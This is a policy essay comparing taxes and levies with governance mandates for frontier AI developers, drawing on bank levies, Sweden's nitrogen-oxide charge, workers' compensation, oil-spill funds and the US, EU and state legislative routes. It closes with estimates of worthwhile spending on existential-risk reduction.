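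Even an auditor with full access usually cannot stop a release. Under the accord, for example, it can only report to the board committee. Financial auditors have more influence because listed companies need their opinion on the accounts. A law could give AI auditors similar influence by forbidding release until the auditor had given a favourable opinion. That would be an approval rule run by a private company instead of a regulator, and the auditor's independence would matter much more.

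Timing also limits what an annual audit can prevent. A developer might release a model in February and replace it in August, before an auditor arrives in December. The auditor could report that the developer had skipped a promised test, and the state could fine the developer, but the public would already have been exposed to the risk.

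## What have levies done in other hazardous industries?

An annual audit may catch a skipped test months later, while a charge can affect the decision to skip it, depending on how the charge is designed. Governments have tried several designs on banks, power stations, employers and oil companies. Economists have measured how some of these charges affected risk, but others did little except raise money.

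### Bank levies after the 2008 crisis

When large banks failed in 2008, taxpayers and other businesses bore much of the cost. A bank that borrows heavily is more likely to fail, because it has little of its owners' money (equity) to absorb losses. In 2010 the International Monetary Fund proposed a levy on bank borrowing, and 14 members of the European Union had introduced some form of bank levy by the end of 2012. In *Bank Taxes, Bailouts and Financial Crises*, Keen (2018) calls these levies a wholly new development in tax policy and quotes the British government's aim of moving banks away from "risky funding models".

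Eleven of the 14 levies were charged on what a bank owed, usually leaving out deposits that deposit insurance already covered. The rates were low. Britain charged 0.088% a year on borrowing above £20 billion, and half as much on long-term borrowing. A bank with £420 billion of short-term borrowing would owe £352 million a year, and £8.8 million less for every £10 billion it replaced with equity. Germany put the money into a fund for dealing with failing banks. Britain did not reserve its revenue for any purpose, which strictly makes its levy a tax.

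*Can taxes tame the banks?* (Devereux, Johannesen and Vella, 2015) followed 2,754 European banks from 2004 to 2012 and compared changes at banks that faced a levy with changes at banks of similar size that did not. The levies raised the ratio of equity to assets by about 1.3 percentage points, mostly because banks added equity, and total lending did not fall.

But the banks also bought riskier assets. Regulators give each type of asset a risk weight, which is close to zero for a safe government bond and higher for most loans to companies. At banks that faced a levy, the average risk weight rose by about 4 percentage points. The table shows the effect of both changes on a bank with the average equity and risk weight in the sample.

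| Per €100 of assets | Before the levy | With the levy, same assets | With the levy, riskier assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | €9.0 | €10.3 | €10.3 |
| Risk-weighted assets | €64 | €64 | €68 |
| Equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | 14.1% | 16.1% | 15.1% |

The extra equity alone would have raised the last ratio by 2 points. The riskier assets cancelled about half of that gain.

### How a partial charge moves risk elsewhere

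The shift comes from the levy's interaction with an older rule, which requires banks to hold a minimum amount of capital for each euro of risk-weighted assets. Banks that fall short face penalties such as limits on dividends and bonuses, so they keep a margin above the minimum. When a levy makes borrowing more expensive, a bank borrows less and its margin grows. It can then use part of that margin to hold riskier assets that earn more, without paying any extra levy on them.

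The temptation to take extra risk with assets is strongest at a bank the government is likely to rescue. Lenders normally demand more interest from a bank that takes more risk, but they have less reason to if they expect taxpayers to repay them. In Devereux and colleagues' model, a bank certain of rescue takes so much extra risk that the levy does not make it safer.

Nobody can directly observe a bank's chance of being rescued, so the researchers grouped the banks by how much capital each had held in 2008. The levies made the banks with more capital safer, but in most tests they had little or no effect on the total risk of the banks with less capital, which were the most likely to fail.

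A tax on training compute might move risk in a similar way. A developer could train a smaller model and, to keep its customers, give the model more access to outside systems or spend less time testing it. The banking result does not apply exactly, because AI developers have no equivalent of the capital minimum that causes it. But a charge on one source of danger gives a company no reason to limit the others, and may lead it to rely on them more.

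Rules can have the same weakness. Devereux and colleagues expect banks to respond the same way to the leverage ratio, a newer rule that limits banks' borrowing however risky their assets are. They propose charging for both kinds of risk, and the European Union was moving towards levies that took several kinds into account.

They also cite a model by the economists Perotti and Suarez, in which a tax works better than a rule when some banks have more valuable uses for borrowed money than others, but a rule works better when some banks are more willing to gamble. If frontier developers differ mainly in how much danger they will accept, the same reasoning favours a rule, because the boldest developer would pay the tax and carry on.

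### Did the levies make banks safer overall?

The evidence that banks moved risk is stronger than the evidence that they reduced it. When Devereux and colleagues compared banks only with others in the same region of Europe, the extra equity and the riskier assets cancelled out. The share prices of listed banks became less volatile, which suggests some improvement, but this measure covers only about 120 banks. Banks that faced a levy also wrote off more bad loans, so the extra risk in their assets was probably real. The 2019 journal version of *Can taxes tame the banks?* refers cautiously to "any reduction in total risk".

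Célérier, Kick and Ongena partly disagree in a later paper, *Taxing Bank Leverage* (2018). They examined levies in seven European countries together with a Belgian tax break for equity, which also made borrowing less attractive. They too found more equity and higher average risk weights. But they argue that the official weights exaggerate the risk of lending to companies compared with holding securities, so a bank that moves from securities into loans can look riskier than it is. On their main measure of total risk, the Z-score, which compares a bank's profits and equity with the swings in its returns, banks became safer.

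Devereux and colleagues rejected the Z-score because it needs several years of data and they could observe most banks only twice after the levies began. The two studies also disagree on whether banks with little equity added more of it than other banks. Célérier and colleagues found that they did, while Devereux and colleagues found the opposite.

Their estimates of the size of the response differ even more. Taken at face value, Devereux and colleagues' figures imply that a levy of 0.1% raises equity by about 1.2 percentage points of assets, whereas Célérier and colleagues' imply roughly 0.1 points. A government that used the wrong study could set its rate too high or too low by a factor of ten.

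Other taxes can also work against a levy. Companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profit but not dividends, so an ordinary profits tax encourages borrowing. If a bank borrows €100 at 2% interest and pays profits tax at 30%, the deduction saves it 60 cents a year, while a levy at Germany's top rate of 0.06% costs it 6 cents. *Interactions between bank levies and corporate taxes* (Bremus, Schmidt and Tonzer, 2019) studied 2,771 banks from 2006 to 2014 and found that levies reduced borrowing less where profits taxes were higher, and had no detectable effect where those taxes were highest. Subsidies for data centres, such as Virginia's, could weaken a compute tax in the same way.

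Banks across the European Union passed part of the levies on to customers through higher interest rates on loans, according to research cited by Bremus and colleagues. A levy can still change behaviour when this happens, because a bank that borrows less than its competitors pays less and can keep the difference. Revenue was also hard to predict. In Germany, it fell short of what the government expected, according to *Taxing banks* (Buch, Hilberg and Tonzer, 2016).

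### Sweden's refunded charge on nitrogen oxides

Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides is tied much more closely to the harm. These gases form when fuel burns, and they acidify soil and pollute water. In 1992 Sweden began charging large power stations, factories and waste incinerators for each kilogram they released. It returned the money to the same plants in proportion to the energy each produced, as the OECD's *The Swedish Tax on Nitrogen Oxide Emissions* describes. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's rules set the rate at 50 Swedish kronor (SEK) per kilogram.

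Suppose the scheme covered only two plants, which produced equal amounts of energy. One releases 20 tonnes a year and pays SEK 1 million, while the other releases 60 tonnes and pays SEK 3 million. Each gets back half of the SEK 4 million, so the cleaner plant gains SEK 1 million and the dirtier one loses the same amount. Together they pay nothing after the refunds, but each can still improve its own net payment by cutting its emissions.

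The refund weakens that incentive, but less so when more plants share it. If the dirtier plant cut its emissions by a tonne, it would pay SEK 50,000 less, but the pool would shrink by the same amount and its refund would fall by SEK 25,000. With 100 equal plants, its refund would fall by only SEK 500. This is why *Refunded emission payments* says that a refunded charge gives essentially the same incentive as a tax when there are many producers. There are few frontier AI developers, and if six equal companies shared a refund, each would lose a sixth of what it saved on the levy by becoming safer.

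*Diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla, Coria and colleagues, 2014) found some sign of a related problem. Market power in the heat and power industry seemed to reduce investment in equipment that cleans exhaust gases.

The refund also removes the pressure to produce less. In the two-plant example, an ordinary tax would raise the price of energy, so people would use less of it. The refund gives the money back to the plants for producing energy. *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments* counts this as a loss compared with a tax. Refunding an AI charge by tokens sold would likewise reward developers for selling more. That would suit a government that wanted safer models without reducing AI use, but not one that wanted to slow development.

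Sweden could run the scheme only because it could measure each plant's emissions, which it required plants to monitor continuously. A plant without approved equipment pays as if it released 250 milligrams for every megajoule of fuel it burned. If each plant in the example burned 100 gigawatt-hours of fuel a year, one without the equipment would be charged SEK 4.5 million for 90 tonnes of emissions. The cleaner plant would save SEK 3.5 million on the charge by measuring. The economist Thomas Sterner points out that the refund also gives clean plants a reason to want their emissions measured. He lists a high price and a focus on selected plants among the scheme's other lessons.

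Swedish firms emitted less nitrogen oxide per unit of energy when the inflation-adjusted charge on those emissions was higher, and also after Sweden raised the rate in 2008. Larsson (2015) found this in *Emission efficiency and the Swedish charge and refund system for nitrogen oxides*, a master's thesis using data on individual firms from 1992 to 2013. When she analysed industries separately, the effect was statistically significant in the wood industry. But Sweden introduced the charge to supplement existing regulation, and every plant faced the same rate at any one time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the charge alone.

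### Insurance premiums that follow injuries

American workers' compensation also ties what a firm pays to the harm it does, although the payment usually goes to an insurer. It covers workers hurt on the job, whoever was at fault. The insurer bases the premium on the firm's payroll and the usual injury rate for its kind of work, then adjusts it for the firm's own injury record. That record counts for more in larger firms, and a very large firm's premium depends only on it. If such a firm paid $10 million a year and halved its injuries, it would eventually save about $5 million a year. A small firm whose record determined only a tenth of its premium would save 5% by halving its injuries.

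When states replaced lawsuits with workers' compensation in the early twentieth century, the share of payroll that went to accident victims rose by 75% to 200%, according to *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*. Many people expected employers to respond by preventing accidents. But insurance can also increase accidents if workers take less care because they know they will be compensated, an effect economists call moral hazard.

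*Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi, 1989) tested whether higher benefits for injured workers make work safer, by raising employers' premiums, or more dangerous, through moral hazard. It combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal data on deaths at work to estimate how death rates varied with benefits. The incentive for employers outweighed any moral hazard, and the estimates imply that deaths would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation.

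That figure is a projection, because Moore and Viscusi did not observe workplaces without the insurance. But deaths are a better test than injury claims, which workers can exaggerate. Higher benefits also give workers more reason to claim, so claims can rise even if workplaces become safer. Federal safety rules applied across the country by 1982, while states set their own benefits, which makes it easier to separate the effect of insurance from that of regulation.

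### A levy that pays for oil spills

A levy can also be useful without making anyone more careful. Since the Exxon Valdez tanker disaster of 1989, the United States has relied on the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund to pay for quick responses to spills and to compensate some victims. The money has come mainly from a levy of 9 cents a barrel. The levy covers crude oil arriving at American refineries, imported petroleum products and exports of American crude, according to Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire* (2019).

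A refinery that receives 200,000 barrels of oil a day pays about $6.6 million a year under this levy. It pays the same whether the oil arrives in a well-maintained tanker or a rusting one, so any pressure to prevent spills has to come from elsewhere, such as liability and shipping rules. There is little reason to expect the levy to affect the number of spills, and any effect would be hard to detect.

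The oil spill levy has raised money well when Congress kept it in force. The fund's balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, mainly because of the levy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). But Congress let the levy lapse from 1994 to 2006 and again at the end of 2018. The IRS (2026) announced that it had expired again on December 31, 2025.

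A similar levy on AI developers could build a reserve for responding to accidents. In 2024, the oil fund held almost enough to pay for the $10 billion accident in the opening example. But like the nuclear pool, a levy on AI developers would spread the cost across careful and careless companies alike.

### Australia's levy and its accountability rules

Australia comes closest to a direct comparison of corporate governance duties and levies, because its 2017 budget applied both to the same banks. The Major Bank Levy covers banks with more than A$100 billion in liabilities. Australian Treasury (2019) gives the rate as 0.015% a quarter, so a bank with A$500 billion of taxable liabilities would owe A$300 million a year. The Australian Government (2017) expected five banks to pay a total of about A$1.5 billion a year.

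The Australian government said its major bank levy would reflect the risk that large banks impose on the economy, improve competition and help repair the budget. Opposition senators thought budget repair was the main reason, according to Parliament of Australia's *Major Bank Levy Bill 2017*. Critics also doubted that the levy would make banks more resilient. The Centre for Independent Studies, a think tank, argued that it would cause banks to misprice risk, according to Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bills*. Hawkins (2017) reports that a Senate committee recommended reviewing the levy after two years to see whether it was meeting its aims.

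The governance mandate was the Banking Executive Accountability Regime. In a separate impact statement, the Australian Government (2017) presented it as part of a package to strengthen accountability and competition. It made named executives responsible for particular parts of a bank and required them to take reasonable steps to prevent problems there. It applied to large banks from July 2018 and to other banks a year later.

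*Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations and found that executives felt more accountable and behaved more diligently. Macquarie University's account of the research, *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*, adds that directors found it easier to tell who was responsible when something went wrong. The main complaint was that executives had to document the steps they took. The benefits varied from bank to bank.

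This is encouraging evidence about how managers work, but it comes largely from the managers themselves and the people who report to them. It does not measure whether banks lost less money or became less likely to fail. The banking regulator, APRA, also says the regime has made individual responsibility clearer, though APRA administers it.

The effects of the levy and the accountability rules are also hard to separate. The rules took effect for the four largest banks a year after the levy began, while a royal commission was exposing misconduct across the industry. Smaller banks were subject to the rules without the levy, but they differ from the largest banks in so many other ways that a simple comparison would prove little.

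### What the successful charges have in common

The evidence of reduced harm is strongest for the Swedish charge and workers' compensation. Both deal with harm that happens often and can be counted, and the amount of harm determines much of what a company pays.

| Charge | How often the harm occurs | What determines the bill | When a company pays less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish nitrogen oxides | Continuously | Metered emissions | When it pollutes less |
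| Workers' compensation | Every year across an industry | Payroll and injury records | When it has fewer injuries, especially if it is large |
| Bank levies | In occasional crises | Borrowing | When it borrows less, even if its assets are riskier |
| Oil spill levy | From time to time | Barrels of oil | When it handles less oil |
| A tax on training compute | No catastrophe so far | Compute | When it trains less, even if it tests less |

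Severe AI risk lacks all three features. A large factory has enough injuries for an insurer to tell within a few years whether it is becoming safer. If a developer's models had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the first catastrophe would take a century on average. No instrument can measure that 1% in the meantime the way a meter measures smoke. Officials can count quantities such as compute and revenue, but these are only loosely related to the risk.

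Levies are better suited to smaller AI failures, such as leaks of customers' data, bad advice and break-ins by AI agents, which may happen often enough for a government or insurer to charge for them. But an injured worker has a reason to report the injury, while a developer may be the only one who knows that its agent broke into an outside system. Charging for each reported break-in would then give the developer a reason not to report it.

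The Swedish default suggests a partial answer. If testers can measure something, such as the share of attempted attacks that get past a model's safeguards, a government could assume a bad result and charge the developer for it until the developer allowed an independent test. Developers with strong safeguards would then want the test. But the result would be only a rough guide to the chance of a catastrophe, and a developer might improve its score while neglecting dangers the test did not cover.

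## Which instrument can governments enact and enforce?

A charge tied to test results would still need a legislature to pass it and an agency to collect it. Legislatures often have separate voting rules for taxes. These rules make a tax easier to pass than a governance mandate in the US Senate, but harder in the European Union and California.

### How a tax gets past the filibuster

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can block them by filibuster. Congress can avoid this for taxes and spending through budget reconciliation. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution, in which they instruct certain committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by a given amount. The committees then write a bill that a simple majority can pass, because Senate debate on it is limited to 20 hours. Faivre and Cen consider this route a significant advantage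 of taxing AI when Congress is otherwise deadlocked.

The Byrd rule keeps non-budget provisions out of reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to a provision that is "extraneous" to the budget, and its supporters then need 60 votes to save it, which they rarely get. Up to 2022, objections succeeded at least in part on 73 of 83 occasions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process*.

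A duty to set up a board safety committee would almost certainly break the Byrd rule, because it would not change federal spending or revenue. Adding a fine would probably not help, because the rule also covers provisions whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to their other effects (Congressional Research Service, *The Senate's Byrd Rule*, 2025).

Even a large effect on the budget may count as incidental. In 2015 Republicans wanted to repeal the duty to have health insurance. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, objected, even though repealing it and a similar duty on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. She did let them cut the tax penalty for being uninsured to zero. By the same logic, Congress could probably use reconciliation to tax frontier developers' compute, but not to order them to hire auditors.

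A tax that rewarded safety work would be harder to pass through reconciliation. The Byrd rule permits definitions that help determine what each taxpayer owes, so a deduction for safety tests might be allowed. But in 2017 the parliamentarian objected to extending a tax break to homeschooling, because it changed policy substantially and had little effect on revenue. A detailed definition of an acceptable safety test could meet the same objection. Reconciliation therefore favours simple taxes, which are the least able to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

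Congress can sometimes pass a rule by making it a condition of federal funding. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a reconciliation bill. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband funds, and the parliamentarian cleared that version, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Congress could attach safety conditions to federal funds in the same way, but developers that did not take the money could ignore them.

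### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. They could pass a tax through reconciliation without any Republican votes, even if five of their own senators opposed it. A governance mandate would need the votes of four Republican senators even if every Democrat supported it.

President Trump can veto either measure, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes in favour.

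| Republican votes needed | Tax, through reconciliation | Governance mandate |
|---|---|---|
| If the president signs | None | 4 senators |
| If the president vetoes | 11 senators and 31 representatives | 11 senators and 31 representatives |

The simple majority is therefore useful only for a tax that the president will sign. Since 1980 Congress has considered 29 reconciliation bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026). Presidents vetoed four, and none of those became law.

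Some Democrats want to send Trump a reconciliation bill anyway. Faler reports in *Democrats weigh reconciliation bill, even if it's doomed* that they expect it to fail but want to set out their platform before the 2028 election. Representative Don Beyer, a senior member of the House tax committee, would rather work on laws that can pass now. Other lawmakers are reluctant to vote for tax increases that will never take effect.

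It is hard to predict what Trump would sign. He champions data centres but has told communities to make their developers pay, and Akin thinks he might turn to a policy of "build and tax". He also signed the White House accord, so he might accept a mandate that made its four steps binding. Supporters could also attach such a mandate to a bill he needs. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers are already trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

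The Senate could also abolish the filibuster. The progressive group Indivisible wants Democrats to do so on the first day of the new session, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era, the veto and the filibuster* (2026). A governance mandate would then need only a simple majority too, though the president could still veto it.

### Can a state regulate another state's company?

State bills do not face a U.S. Senate vote or a presidential veto, but state legislatures have less power over boards than Congress does. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs the relations between its directors, officers and shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California but are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs the duties their directors owe them.

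California has tried to set board rules for companies incorporated in other states. In 2018 it required listed companies headquartered in California to have women on their boards, and in 2020 it required them to have directors from under-represented groups. State courts struck down both laws in 2022 for violating the California constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The rulings did not settle whether California can impose other board rules on Delaware companies, such as requiring a safety committee.

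SB 53 mostly avoids the problem because it leaves the board's make-up to the developer. Delaware could go further, but a company that disliked its rules could reincorporate, as Tesla did when it moved to Texas in 2024. Congress can override the doctrine. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, set requirements for listed companies' audit committees wherever the companies were incorporated.

### When disclosure counts as speech

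Disclosure laws face a different objection, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. xAI is using this argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that much depends on how closely the judges examine the law. xAI wants the strictest test, which could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, while California wants the most lenient. The trial court chose a test in between and refused to suspend the law.

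xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, whose judges also seemed doubtful at a hearing in November 2026. They cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*.

Courts are usually more lenient towards laws that require disclosure of plain facts, such as the date of a security breach, than towards laws that require opinions. A developer's assessment of its own catastrophic risk is partly an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online services report on how their products might harm children, partly because it forced them to give opinions. A tax largely avoids this kind of dispute, but a developer could use the ruling against SB 53. The state could reply that SB 53 concerns deaths and large-scale damage, not what people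 may read online.

### State taxes and federal pre-emption

States' taxing powers are also limited. The federal constitution protects trade between states, so a state may tax only a fair share of a national company's business and may not favour local firms. If a developer earned 10% of its $20 billion in revenue from Californians, California might tax that $2 billion but not the full $20 billion. Congress has also barred states from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. That could rule out a tax on AI legal advice, for instance, if the state did not tax similar advice from a human lawyer.

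In California, a tax increase needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of the legislature, while a law like SB 53 needs only a majority. A regulatory fee does not count as a tax if it covers no more than the reasonable cost of oversight.

Congress can override state laws (pre-emption), and governance duties look more exposed to this than taxes. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, and the list does not include taxes. Trahan's rewrite would not override the stricter state laws.

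In December 2025, without waiting for Congress, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws, but pressure can weaken or stop state AI legislation without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a bill much like SB 53 died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

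### Europe's opposite voting rule

Any one of the European Union's 27 governments can normally block a tax measure. The AI Act passed as a single-market rule, which needs only the European Parliament's approval and a qualified majority of governments, meaning at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population.

In 2018 the European Commission proposed a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies. The plan failed because a few governments, including those of Ireland and Sweden, opposed it. France and some other countries then introduced their own taxes. A few governments could also block a European compute tax.

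The EU can impose some levies and fees without unanimity. During the 2022 energy crisis, governments used an emergency power to impose a temporary levy on fossil-fuel companies' surplus profits by qualified majority. The Digital Services Act, a single-market law, lets the Commission charge the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them. A modest oversight fee for AI developers is therefore more plausible than a corrective tax.

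### Moving the computers or leaving the market

A company can also escape a law by moving. On November 20, 2026, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out a planned project in Finland but gave no rate and had not yet told his officials. Only Congress can impose a tax, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* points out. If Congress taxed compute at home without also taxing American companies' data centres abroad, companies would have another reason to build there.

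Training is easier to move than computing that serves customers. Companies put data centres near foreign customers to answer them faster and to obey local rules on storing data, but neither reason matters much for training, because no customer is waiting for a reply. Chinese developers already rent restricted American chips in data centres outside China, a practice that the US Commerce Department tried to curb with a new rule in November. Developers can therefore train abroad when they have a strong reason to, but it is unclear how many would do so to avoid a modest tax, especially if electricity and chips were scarce elsewhere.

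In a hypothetical example, a developer plans a $1 billion training run in a country that taxes compute at 10%. Training abroad would cost $60 million more but save $100 million in tax, so the developer trains abroad. A second country has no compute tax but requires an outside audit of every model sold there. The audit costs $20 million a year, and the developer's yearly profit in that country is $500 million before that expense. The developer could not avoid the audit by moving its computers, only by leaving the market, which would cost it $480 million a year in profit.

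How easily developers can avoid a tax or a mandate depends on what the law covers, not on which of the two it is. A tax on AI services sold to residents, such as the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, is as hard to avoid as the audit. A mandate that covered only companies headquartered in the country would be easier to avoid. The AI Act applies to any model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it.

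Governments with small markets have less leverage over developers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, that conflicting state rules might drive some services out of the states where compliance is hardest. He mainly meant smaller businesses, and a frontier developer would lose far more by leaving California. But a duty tied to sales, like a token tax, does not cover models that a developer keeps for its own use.

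Governments could limit relocation by acting together. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits, but the United States later won American multinationals an exemption from its main parts. An AI tax would also depend on the United States, since most leading developers are American. Common standards need less agreement than a common tax. The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators, issues standards with no legal force, and its members write them into national law. Audit standards for AI could spread the same way, though some countries might enforce them weakly.

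### Who would enforce the law?

Tax authorities are better equipped to enforce new obligations than AI regulators are. Faivre and Cen point out that companies already know how to file and pay taxes, and that governments know how to audit them. Even a small company can often meet a new tax obligation without hiring a compliance team. The IRS, the American tax agency, still employs tens of thousands of people after heavy cuts in 2025. The European Commission's AI Office had roughly 125 staff that year, and AI regulators have to compete for experts with the companies they oversee.

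Few tax inspectors know how developers train AI models. They can check a developer's revenue or electricity bill, but they would have to ask the understaffed regulator to check a deduction for safety tests.

Companies also find it harder to delay a tax in court. Federal law generally bars them from suing to stop the IRS from assessing or collecting one, so they have to dispute the bill or pay it and ask for a refund. xAI, by contrast, could ask a judge to suspend California's disclosure law. The attorney general has to sue a developer to collect a penalty under SB 53.

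Any instrument will need revision as models change. Congress normally fixes tax rates by statute. The reconciliation bills that became law took an average of 148 days from budget resolution to enactment, and the slowest took 385. Each resolution allows only one bill on revenue, so Congress could usually change a rate through reconciliation about once a year. It could instead let an agency adjust the rate within limits. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for the charge on telecoms companies that subsidises phone and internet service.

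Governance rules can change faster if the legislature leaves the details to others. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation, unless the Parliament or member states' governments object. A developer can rewrite its safety framework even faster, for example after a test reveals a new danger. California's SB 53 does not give the state the power to reject the new version.

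## How could a levy and governance duties be combined?

A government can apply both a levy and governance duties to the same developer. The levy can fund the regulator that enforces the duties, or the government can lower the levy's rate for developers that an auditor finds to be careful. The tax system can also cover part of the cost of safety research, and the law can reduce penalties for developers that look for their own failures and report them.

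### A levy that pays for oversight

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union charges the largest online platforms and search engines a fee to fund their supervision. According to the European Commission (2023), no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income. The Commission divides its estimated costs among the services it supervises, then adjusts each bill for the number of users. If supervision cost €50 million a year and covered 25 services, the basic charge would be €2 million, and a service with twice the average number of users would owe €4 million.

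A company with €10 billion in profit can't owe more than €5 million, and a company that makes a loss owes nothing. Meta complained to Insurance Journal (2025) that other companies have to make up the difference, even when the loss-making company has many users. This problem could be more serious for AI, because a frontier developer may spend more than it earns for years while it trains very capable models.

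In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on procedural grounds. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the Commission had set out its method for counting users in decisions on individual companies. It should have used a delegated act, a general rule that the Parliament or member states' governments can reject. The court found no fault with the duty to pay, so it left the fees in force for up to 12 months after its rulings became final. Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat have since filed new suits over the user counts and the use of group-wide profits, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

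Britain uses a simpler formula. Its media regulator, Ofcom, divides the cost of enforcing the Online Safety Act among liable companies by charging each the same percentage of its "qualifying worldwide revenue". Companies with less than £250 million of such revenue pay nothing. Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026) gives an expected rate of 0.02% to 0.03%, so a company with £20 billion of such revenue would owe £4 million to £6 million. Ofcom sent the first invoices in October 2026.

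Only revenue connected with the regulated parts of a service counts toward the online safety fee. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) tells companies to divide mixed revenue on a "just and reasonable basis" and explain their method. A senior manager must also declare that the evidence is accurate and complete, so the fee comes with a small governance duty. A levy on AI revenue would need similar rules.

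Meta is challenging the British fee too. Its lawyer argued that the method leaves "a handful of companies" paying most of Ofcom's costs, according to Anews' *Meta challenges UK media regulator over fees, fines* (2026). CNA's *Meta challenges UK media regulator over online safety fees* reports that Ofcom may have to refund fees if Meta wins. The court had not ruled by October 30. An AI regulator with only six fee-payers would be even more vulnerable to a suit by one of them. If one stopped paying, the other five would each pay a fifth more.

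Neither fee gives a platform a direct reason to be safer, so any effect on safety comes from how the regulator spends the money.

### What drug companies' fees did to speed and independence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on this kind of money since 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies for reviewing new medicines. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. In return, the FDA accepts targets such as deciding on most standard applications within ten months. The fees paid for many more reviewers, and typical review times roughly halved in the first decade.

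Fees now pay for about two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. Congress must renew the programme every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets with the industry. Critics fear that the FDA has come to treat drug companies as its customers. At first, the law let the agency spend the fees only on reviewing drugs before approval, not on monitoring them afterwards.

The best-known evidence of harm concerns the deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to need a serious new warning or to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, an agency funded by general taxes could make the same mistakes under the same deadlines. A law could therefore fund AI oversight from a levy but set the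 amount by formula and promise developers no review deadlines.

### How much spending on safety could be worthwhile?

A levy that raised more than the regulator's costs could also pay for safety research. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much such spending would be worthwhile.

Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of national income per head. The next question is how much of the danger money can remove. A simple version of the model gives the answer as

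s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of national income to spend each year and δ is the chance of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the chance of extinction falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so s is also roughly 1.8%.

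The full model gives a much higher baseline for spending. It assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending could in principle remove half of that risk, and spending an entire year's income would remove half of the removable part. Even though people in the model care only about their own lives, they would spend 15.8% of income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

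| Change from the baseline | Worthwhile spending, % of national income a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Chance of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Chance of extinction is 0.1% | 0 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's income removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he can't give an exact figure.

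One percent of American national income is about $300 billion, two and a half times the combined revenue of six developers that earned $20 billion each. No levy on developers could raise that much, so a government that accepted Jones's estimate would also have to use general taxes. A 1% levy on the six developers' revenue would raise $1.2 billion. With the lives of 340 million Americans valued at $10 million each, the levy would be worth paying if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 2.8 million each year.

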